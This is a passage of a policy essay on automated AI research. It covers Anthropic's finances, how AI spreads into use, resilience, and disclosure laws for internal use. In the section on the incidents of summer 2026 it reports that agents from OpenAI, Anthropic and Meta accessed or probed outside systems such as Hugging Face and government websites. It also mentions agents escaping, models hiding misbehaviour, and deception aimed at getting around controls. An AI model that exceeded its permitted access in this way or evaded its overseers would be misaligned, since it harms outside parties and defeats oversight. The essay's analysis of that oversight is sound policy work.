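- Computing costs $69.8 billion in the first year and $116 billion a year after that. This spreads the rest of the commitments due by the end of 2030 evenly.
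- Staff and everything else cost about $10 billion a year, based on the third quarter. Marketing and partners' fees take 19% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026.
- Revenue stays at $68 billion a year if Anthropic keeps selling everything. If it sells only older models, it loses half of this.
- Anthropic divides its computing power as it did in the first half of 2026, when serving paying customers took at most 27%.

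| What Anthropic sells | Computing power for research | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All its models | No change | About 4 years |
| Only older models | Up to 1.2 times as much | Almost 3 years |
| Nothing, and no free access | Up to 1.5 times as much | About 2 years and 3 months |

The gain in chips is small because research already uses most of them. The world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so a 1.5-fold increase equals about four months of normal growth. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the extra chips would increase research effort by about 31%.

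Anthropic already gives up some sales to do research. It told investors that customers want more computing power than it has available, yet it uses at least 66% of its capacity for training, research and internal work. Each dollar it spends on serving customers brings in almost seven dollars of revenue. This suggests it values research more than the extra sales, although much of that research goes into models it intends to sell.

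The first row of the table shows how much the contracts depend on growth. Even if Anthropic kept selling everything, its money would run out in about four years unless revenue rose or investors provided more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

Anthropic might be able to borrow. According to Hindustan Times, it has a $15 billion credit line and can draw up to $77 billion more from Amazon, Broadcom and Google in convertible notes. That money would keep a laboratory with no sales running for about nine months longer. Anthropic could also cancel some contracts. From early 2027, for example, it can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month, at 90 days' notice, but it would also lose the chips that the deal provides.

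Investors could not force Anthropic to resume sales, because its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But they could refuse to buy more shares, and their confidence can change quickly. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October after it disclosed financial details, but its market value was back to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading. Lost customers might be harder to win back, since many of the largest have no long-term contract and could move to a competitor.

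On the same assumptions, selling only older models for just six months would cost much less, about $14 billion or 6% of Anthropic's money. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure models are safe, and said the share sale had strengthened the company's finances.

Premise 5 therefore depends on how soon automated research would produce results. Anthropic could afford to go a year without selling anything, which is long enough for the 30-fold software gain in Eth and Davidson's example. Without sales, it could not fund ten years of gradual progress or several more rounds of building much larger data centres.

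### How much adoption the money requires

A laboratory that funds itself from revenue does not necessarily need most firms to adopt AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that about 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. The top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in 2026.

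Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent earlier, was about 900%. Its total revenue over 12 months was about 13 times that of the year before. If the two measures cover the same period, customers it already had a year earlier account for about 70% of current revenue. A laboratory's budget can therefore grow very quickly while the share of firms using AI rises by only a few percentage points.

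*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of Fortune 500 companies each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. Much of the company's growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Anthropic's budget therefore depends on businesses adopting AI, but mainly on large firms and the kinds of work where adoption has been fastest.

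Sales to the quickest adopters may not be enough for the next few years. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. From late 2027, its computing commitments will average $116 billion a year, far more than its current revenue. If the quickest adopters stop increasing their spending, Anthropic will have to sell to slower ones, and how fast they adopt AI will start to affect its research budget.

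Investors could make up for the missing sales if they expected automated research to pay off. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without it. Salvaggio (2026) doubts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that such improvement is close, but he too calls an intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Investors also look at sales, though, and a laboratory that stopped selling would have to raise money on that promise alone. When Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May, it pointed to annualized revenue of more than $47 billion and said that part of the money would pay for computing power to meet customers' demand.

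### When computing costs outgrow the economy

Even a very successful laboratory cannot keep multiplying its spending for long. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, 4.8 times as much as a year earlier. At that growth rate, its annual spending would rise from about $40 billion to $190 billion after one year, $920 billion after two and $4.4 trillion after three, which is about 15% of American GDP. Growth in spending has to slow well before then. Computing power can grow somewhat faster than spending, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

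Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit growth in computing. The supply of capital already shows signs of strain. Some of Anthropic's chips belong to companies set up to borrow money, buy chips and rent them out, with Broadcom backing the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion and another is worth $63 billion. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may not get all the capacity in its contracts if its partners cannot raise the money for chips. By the time of the first filing, investors' unease about debt-funded data centres had also led technology shares to fall worldwide.

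While AI companies are small compared with the economy, they can increase their revenue by taking a larger share of other firms' spending. Once that share is large, their revenue can keep growing quickly only if the economy does too. AI would then have to raise GDP quickly, which would require a great many organizations to use it. A laboratory could avoid this limit only if automated research improved its algorithms fast enough to make up for the chips it couldn't afford.

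Whether laboratories can advance without selling to the wider economy depends partly on whether AI can automate research before other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argue that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation rather than from research. They estimate that R&D accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and note that the country spends about $5 trillion a year on new capital and $1 trillion on R&D. They also think the planning and computer skills AI would need to automate most research would let it take over many other office jobs first.

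One reply is that AI research may be automated early because researchers are expensive. If the first capable agents cost a lot to run, companies will use them where they replace the highest-paid workers. Research also tolerates mistakes better than many jobs do, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Even if broad automation added more to economic growth, automating research on chips, cyberattacks or weapons could increase a country's power more.

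If Erdil and Barnett are right, laboratories will have plenty of money by the time AI can do most of their research, but only because much of the economy will already have adopted it. If AI can do that research before it is widely adopted, a laboratory will have to pay for the work with its savings, its investors' money and revenue from a limited number of early adopters. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this money could last two or three years.

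## Whether a large jump released at once would spread faster

A laboratory that kept its models to itself for a year or two would eventually have to release what it had built. Premise 6 is that the result matters to the world before that release or soon after. How soon after release it matters depends partly on whether organizations would adopt one very large improvement faster than a series of small ones.

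### What the delay consists of

At least five delays separate a model's release from its wide use, and a more capable model would shorten some much more than others.

| Part of the delay | Would a more capable model shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Building products | Yes, often by a lot |
| Learning to trust the system | Partly; it makes fewer errors, but people give it more serious work, which takes longer to check |
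| Reorganizing work | Disputed |
| Law and liability | Very little |
| Physical equipment | Partly; AI can improve designs, but people still have to build and install things |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program. They add that social media companies' recommendation systems still need up to a million lines of ordinary code around the AI model, though AI that writes code well should shorten that work too. Sometimes the capability exists and only the product is missing. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI first offered one. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 came with software that picks the model for the user.

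Trust takes longer to build because tests before release can mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical-records company, seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

More serious work also needs a longer trial. A hospital that sees no errors in 300 cases can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, it needs 30,000 error-free cases. An emergency department with 200 visits a day, like Duke's, would need two days for the first trial and five months for the second. The short trial might be enough for a system that advises doctors, but not for one that sends patients home by itself.

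Better AI affects legal barriers the least. A model might draft an application for approval in an hour, but a regulator still has to decide on it. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, which the guide attributes to institutions that are hard to reform.

Organizations sometimes avoid slow or expensive steps. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which avoided Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. Changing the industry still took them years of trials, regulatory work and adaptation.

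### The argument from skipped products

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the usual argument for faster spread in June 2024, in "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected three improvements to turn chatbots into a "drop-in remote worker". The AI would learn the background from a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does. It would also work on a problem for weeks rather than minutes and use a computer the way a person does.

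For example, an insurer might use a chatbot to draft letters about claims. A clerk has to copy the details from the company's records, check the draft and paste it into another program. To save much time, the insurer would have to rebuild its records system around the chatbot. A drop-in worker could use the same inbox and screens as the clerk, so the insurer would not have to rebuild anything.

Aschenbrenner thinks firms may still be fitting earlier models into their work when the drop-in worker arrives. They could then abandon the unfinished projects, and the economic value of AI would jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect. A firm that had not yet adopted AI, like most of those in the Census survey, would have lost little by waiting.

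This is a strong argument about office work, but easy replacement does not guarantee a large gain. An insurer that gave each clerk's job to an AI worker would keep the queues and approvals of a process designed for people, much like a factory that installed electric motors without changing its layout. But if the AI worker cost a tenth of a clerk's salary, the insurer would save money immediately, whereas factories did not when they first electrified.

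Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what people in an organization know is never written down, so an AI worker could not learn the whole job by reading every message. But new employees start without that knowledge too, and Aschenbrenner notes that a smart one is quite useful after a month.

He limits the argument to jobs that people can do remotely, and concedes that robotics might take longer and that regulation or society's choices could easily slow AI in medicine and law. He expects automated researchers to solve the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything, but better research would not by itself change a hospital's legal duties. *The Leopold Model*, a response to his essays, calls his timelines "strangely slow" once drop-in workers exist.

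### Why a sudden jump might spread more slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor base their reply on their view that the main barriers to diffusion lie outside the AI system. The guide adds that people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while reforms that need many parties to agree are much less certain.

The guide also says that users of earlier technologies had a buffer of time to adjust. People who got dial-up internet at home in the 1990s had often tried it at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. The early internet was slow and had few websites, so they learned to use it as it grew. People can now use each new AI capability on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, although it feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new.

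A very large jump would leave even less time to learn. A hospital that had used five versions of a system would know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect from the sixth. It would know much less about a system that arrived without those earlier versions, and its insurer and regulator would have no past cases to base their rules on.

Self-driving cars give this argument some support. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which expanded cautiously, with Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. They consider the loss of Cruise's licence a big part of the reason it fell behind. But Cruise's problem was haste rather than a sudden gain in capability, and a car that was clearly much safer than its rivals might have won approval sooner.

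### Three small steps or one large one

To see how these arguments fit together, suppose every new model goes through two phases. In the first, which takes four years however good the model is, regulators write rules, insurers decide who pays for errors and firms install equipment. In the second, firms reorganize their work, which takes less time if the model can do more of a job by itself.

| Model | Release | Fixed phase | Reorganization | In wide use |
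|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helps with some tasks | Year 0 | 4 years | 6 years | Year 10 |
| B: does most tasks with help | Year 1 | 4 years | 4 years | Year 9 |
| C: does the whole job | Year 2 | 4 years | 1 year | Year 7 |

Model C would be in wide use in year 7, three years before model A, so firms would do best to skip A and B, as Aschenbrenner expects. C also spreads in half the time A takes, because it is more capable. It would be in wide use in the same year even if the laboratory had never released A and B.

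The order of releases matters only if it changes one of the phases.

| Assumption | C in wide use if A and B came first | C in wide use if the laboratory releases only C |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed phase starts again for each model | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| Rules and equipment for A also work for C | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| Alarm at a sudden jump doubles the fixed phase | Year 7 | Year 11 |
| No fixed phase | Year 3 | Year 3 |

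Faster research would also allow an earlier release. If automated research produced C immediately, the laboratory could release it in year 0, and it would be in wide use by year 5. Gradual releases would bring C into wide use at least as soon if the rules for A also worked for C.

The result is very different if ordinary research is slow. If each step took five years, C would come out in year 10. Firms could start reorganizing immediately under the existing rules, and C would be in wide use in year 11. Automated research would bring wide use forward to year 5. The fixed phase would still keep C from having large effects soon after its release, but people would have six fewer years to prepare for them.

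The fixed phase can be very long where AI makes decisions about individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 such uses, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Some software work has almost no fixed phase. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. One engineer, supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time, completed it in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost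 about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the new code worked at first, and the compiler later found about 16,000 errors. The copies of Claude fixed these and then worked through the failing tests. Bun already had more than a million automatic checks that worked equally well for the old code and the new.

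Companies' accounts of their own agents need some caution. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Google for describing such a project without releasing the full prompt, the code or the logs. Sumner works for Anthropic, and his project was a single case, but he describes several false starts and 19 errors that the new version introduced, and outsiders can inspect the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, which indicates that Anthropic gives the new version to its customers.

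Still, releasing the rewritten Bun took longer than rewriting it. Claude Code began using the new version on 17 June, 34 days after Sumner merged it into the main codebase. On 19 July, 66 days after the merge, Willison noted that Bun's own users could still get it only as a test version.

The rewrite is good evidence that better AI can shorten one part of the delay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists integration with old computer systems among the obstacles that are "structural, not incidental", but AI might now quickly replace many old systems that have thorough tests. Those without good tests would be harder to replace.

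Hospitals and courts have little in common with Bun. A hospital can't run a million checks overnight to find out whether a new way of discharging patients is safe. Sumner could approve the new code himself and his team could fix its errors later, but a hospital needs many people to agree and may not be able to undo a wrong discharge.

In court, reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good filing, so software cannot simply mark one as correct. Better AI might make courts slower. The guide warns that competition in legal services can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides submitted five times as many arguments, the judge would have five times as much to read.

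### Models that laboratories release to a few users

The laboratories have not released their most capable models to everyone at once. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix software weaknesses as part of Project Glasswing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September 2026 and said paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities.

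These restrictions delay more capable models longer, because a laboratory has more reason to hold back a model that could do more harm. A very large jump might therefore reach the public in stages, giving people some time to learn about it and write rules.

Restricted access can still produce benefits quickly in software. A company with early access can use AI to find a flaw in its software and send users the fix in an update. A hospital with early access to an equally capable medical model would still have to test it, train staff and settle who was liable for mistakes.

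### Attackers do not have to reorganize

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Reliability also matters less to attackers. A tool that fails nine times out of ten is useless for treating patients, but someone who attacks 1,000 computers with it could break into 100.

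In the example, an attacker would skip the fixed phase and nearly all of the reorganization. Restricting access helps for a while, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. The two also name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk. Attackers could use a new capability within days of getting it, while a hospital might need years to replace the old equipment they target.

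## Whether resilience can answer gains that never reach the market

Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the answer to attackers who adopt AI faster than their targets do. Resilience is harder to build if a model matters before its developer releases it, the other possibility in premise 6.

### Many defences instead of one

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risks. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) defended it in May against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast of slow effects on jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products.

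Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have an advantage in using them because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

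For AI, they want governments to fund practice attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in those systems. Biological attacks also require materials, special equipment and practical skill, so governments could screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These defences would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

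Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this underwhelming. This is a serious weakness in their approach, which relies on the same slow institutions that they expect to delay AI's benefits.

### When an intervention is "extraordinary"

Kapoor and Narayanan call some government interventions extraordinary, which they treat as a matter of degree. They give three marks:

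- The intervention restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, rather than harm that has occurred.
- The burden falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse.
- The government bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They argue that such interventions take a lot of effort and would not work well for AI. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was possible only because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to add more and more controls, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on where researchers may travel. A single discovery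 that made training cheaper could make all of these controls ineffective.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They do not object to every restriction, and they consider voluntary testing before release and export controls on chips fairly modest.

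On 12 June 2026, a few weeks after their essay, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic because of concerns about Mythos's cyber capabilities. The decision had all three marks, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it unprecedented. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. It argues that the president now in effect licenses new models without explicit authority from Congress.

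Kapoor and Narayanan's case is about the misuse of publicly available models, so it applies less well to internal use. An order that stops sales may leave the developer as the model's main user, which would widen the gap between what the developer knows and what the public knows. A law requiring laboratories to report on their internal use would have few of the three marks, because it would not have to restrict anything and the duty would fall on the company whose own agents create the risk. A legal limit on automated research would be more extraordinary, because it would restrict the work before it had caused harm.

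### What defenders cannot learn from an unreleased model

Defenders learn what to protect by using a new model, as the companies in Project Glasswing did, and by seeing the harm it causes. When only the developer uses a model, outsiders usually can't do either, so they prepare for the latest public model instead.

Suppose the best models improve by 10 points a year on some index, and a laboratory releases each one three months after finishing it. Just before a release, the best model outsiders know about is 2.5 points behind the laboratory's best. If the pace doubles and the laboratory waits a year to release each model, the gap grows to 20 points.

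General defences would still help if someone stole an unreleased model or its agents escaped, since a hospital with up-to-date software is harder to break into whoever attacks it. These defences would protect much less against a developer that misused its own model. Chan and colleagues warn that if research needs far fewer people, a handful of them could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks inside or outside the company.

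Chan and colleagues also point out that the order in which capabilities arrive matters. If automated research produced AI that could predict attacks before it produced AI that could help with biological weapons, acceleration might make people safer. But safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research, partly because a model that hides its misbehaviour is hard to assess. Workers and institutions may not adapt any faster than before. Rapid progress could push governments into hasty, unenforceable rules, but it could also prompt useful reforms.

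Laboratories have a financial reason not to hold models back for long. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison, Dean Ball notes that a laboratory recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Long delays are therefore expensive but still possible, since Anthropic has enough money to sell only older models for six months.

### The incidents of summer 2026

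Outsiders did learn something from the laboratories' internal work in 2026, because some of it went wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed, or tried to access, outside systems during tests. The table covers three cases, with dates from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Fortune, the Anadolu Agency and the Associated Press.

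| Developer | What its agents reached or probed | When the public learned | Who learned late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | OpenAI, which found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers |
| Anthropic | Three outside organizations, in tests dating back to April | 30 July, from Anthropic | The public, up to three or four months afterwards |
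| OpenAI | American government websites, during the summer | By 25 September, from OpenAI | The public, after the summer's tests |

The Hugging Face case partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could detect the intruder without knowing which model was behind the attack.

In the other two cases, the public did not find out until the developer disclosed the incident. All three incidents became visible only because agents had reached systems outside the laboratory. If a model doubled the pace of its developer's research without leaving the company's computers, there would be no victim to report it. Visible accidents are therefore a poor measure of how fast a laboratory is advancing.

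OpenAI wrote in September that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". It asked Congress for mandatory rules, including clear requirements to report incidents. The Next Web notes that one such requirement, written notice when a model gets around security controls, would cover the same kind of problem OpenAI had just had.

### Rules that already reach internal use

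Several laws and voluntary commitments let someone outside the research team see how a developer uses its AI internally. They differ in who sees this and how quickly.

| Measure | What it makes visible | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months; 15 days for most incidents |
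| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Very large models; risk reports; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Two weeks for very large models; by release for risk reports; 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans; safety incidents | The public for plans; the state for incidents | From January 2027, with 72 hours for incidents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Results of an outside audit | An independent auditor | Once a year from 2028 |
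| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | The evaluators | Immediately for them; later for the public |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the board | No enforceable deadline |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct of the laws. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of that risk. The public does not see the summaries, which are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule.

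The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents could therefore break into another company's systems without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt and they had not deceived their developer.

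The EU AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and it generally excludes research and testing before then. However, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a threshold of training compute, which can happen before release. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice also agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. But they do not have to submit the full risk report until they put the model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need one.

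New York's law resembles California's but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes Illinois' yearly audits as the first legally required for large AI models. A federal draft bill would go further by requiring large laboratories to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

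The voluntary steps can work sooner. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators can see a change as it happens, but the company may still control what they publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's report. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that dropped out would face mainly political pressure and bad publicity.

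### Dean Ball's proposals

Ball has long favoured transparency over detailed safety rules. His draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, combined developer disclosure with a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary regulations. By February 2026 he had come to think automated research needed something more.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover internal use, but neither provides a way to check that laboratories follow their own safety plans. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without an audit. Less than a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball takes no side on the accusation, but points out that no trusted body existed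 to settle it.

Ball proposes private organizations of experts, overseen by federal agencies, that would check whether laboratories do what they claim. They could also report to the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. No new law would be necessary, since an insurer could require a laboratory to pass these checks before covering it. He estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, checks on Anthropic would cost up to about $68 million a year, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

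Ball does not want the government to set safety standards yet, because he thinks officials would probably make current practice worse. He acknowledges that under his own proposal the checks could become a box-ticking exercise, the organizations could grow too close to the industry, or the costs could keep new companies out. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects to letting developers choose and pay the people who check them. He would rather require liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. The two ideas overlap, since Ball would also let insurers demand checks.

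In mid-2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a policy team. He explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that governments tend to regulate at the point of public release, while many of the most important decisions will concern internal deployment. He expects automated research to bring continuous rather than sudden change, but he thinks a 10% chance of a sudden leap is enough to justify planning now, including deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a response.

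One of Ball's ideas is for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to announce that it would not treat narrowly defined cooperation on safety as a cartel. Laboratories could then discuss a slowdown without fearing that the agency would prosecute them, although Ball is sceptical of slowdowns. He warns that the exemption must not cover anything like Anthropic's plan to make Fable worse at helping people build rival models. Ball's new job gives him a stake in these rules, but he called for outside checks before he took it.

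### Whether disclosure comes in time

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that transparency, incident reports and audits are resilience measures. Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides support. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) combines federal rules for laboratories with a plan to make the country more resilient. Outsiders who learn about a model through reports can start to prepare before its release.

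This reply answers much of the objection, but it makes resilience depend partly on AI developers. A hospital can improve its computer security without the cooperation of Anthropic or OpenAI, while learning about their unreleased models requires access that they may not want to give. Getting that access therefore requires some rules for developers, even if those rules do not restrict what they build.

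Critics answer that disclosure could come too late. In Eth and Davidson's example, software improves 30-fold within a year of full automation. If reporting periods started when full automation began, the software would be more than four times better by the first quarterly summary and more than eight times better by a six-monthly audit. A yearly audit would come only after the whole gain. Writing and reviewing each report could add weeks to the delay. Embedded evaluators could notice the change much sooner, but they would need a way to warn the government immediately.

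Audits also require tests, measures of self-improvement and qualified assessors that do not yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint. It says these will probably take years to develop, and it warns Congress against overriding state laws before the federal replacements are ready. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that OpenAI wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to treat self-improvement as an urgent priority and to develop standards for assessing it.

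*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that a laboratory with good automated monitors could pass the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose even if its staff no longer understood the research. Auditors would therefore have to test the staff's understanding separately.

One response is to build these powers before anyone knows whether they will be needed. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should spend heavily now to keep their options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, summarizes its first steps as requiring companies to publish information and report confidentially to the government, and then setting up audits. LawAI bases the case on a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about its risks, and the view that governments will probably have to oversee it eventually. ARI (2026), a blueprint for federal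 legislation, also calls for minimum safety standards and independent checks.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the proposed metrics in confidence, such as the division of computing power, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a sudden change at one laboratory, which is the case that most needs a quick response.

Some organizations need more warning than others. With three months' notice of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, a large software company could use its existing tools to fix many of the flaws in its own code. But a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment would have to start long before the model existed.
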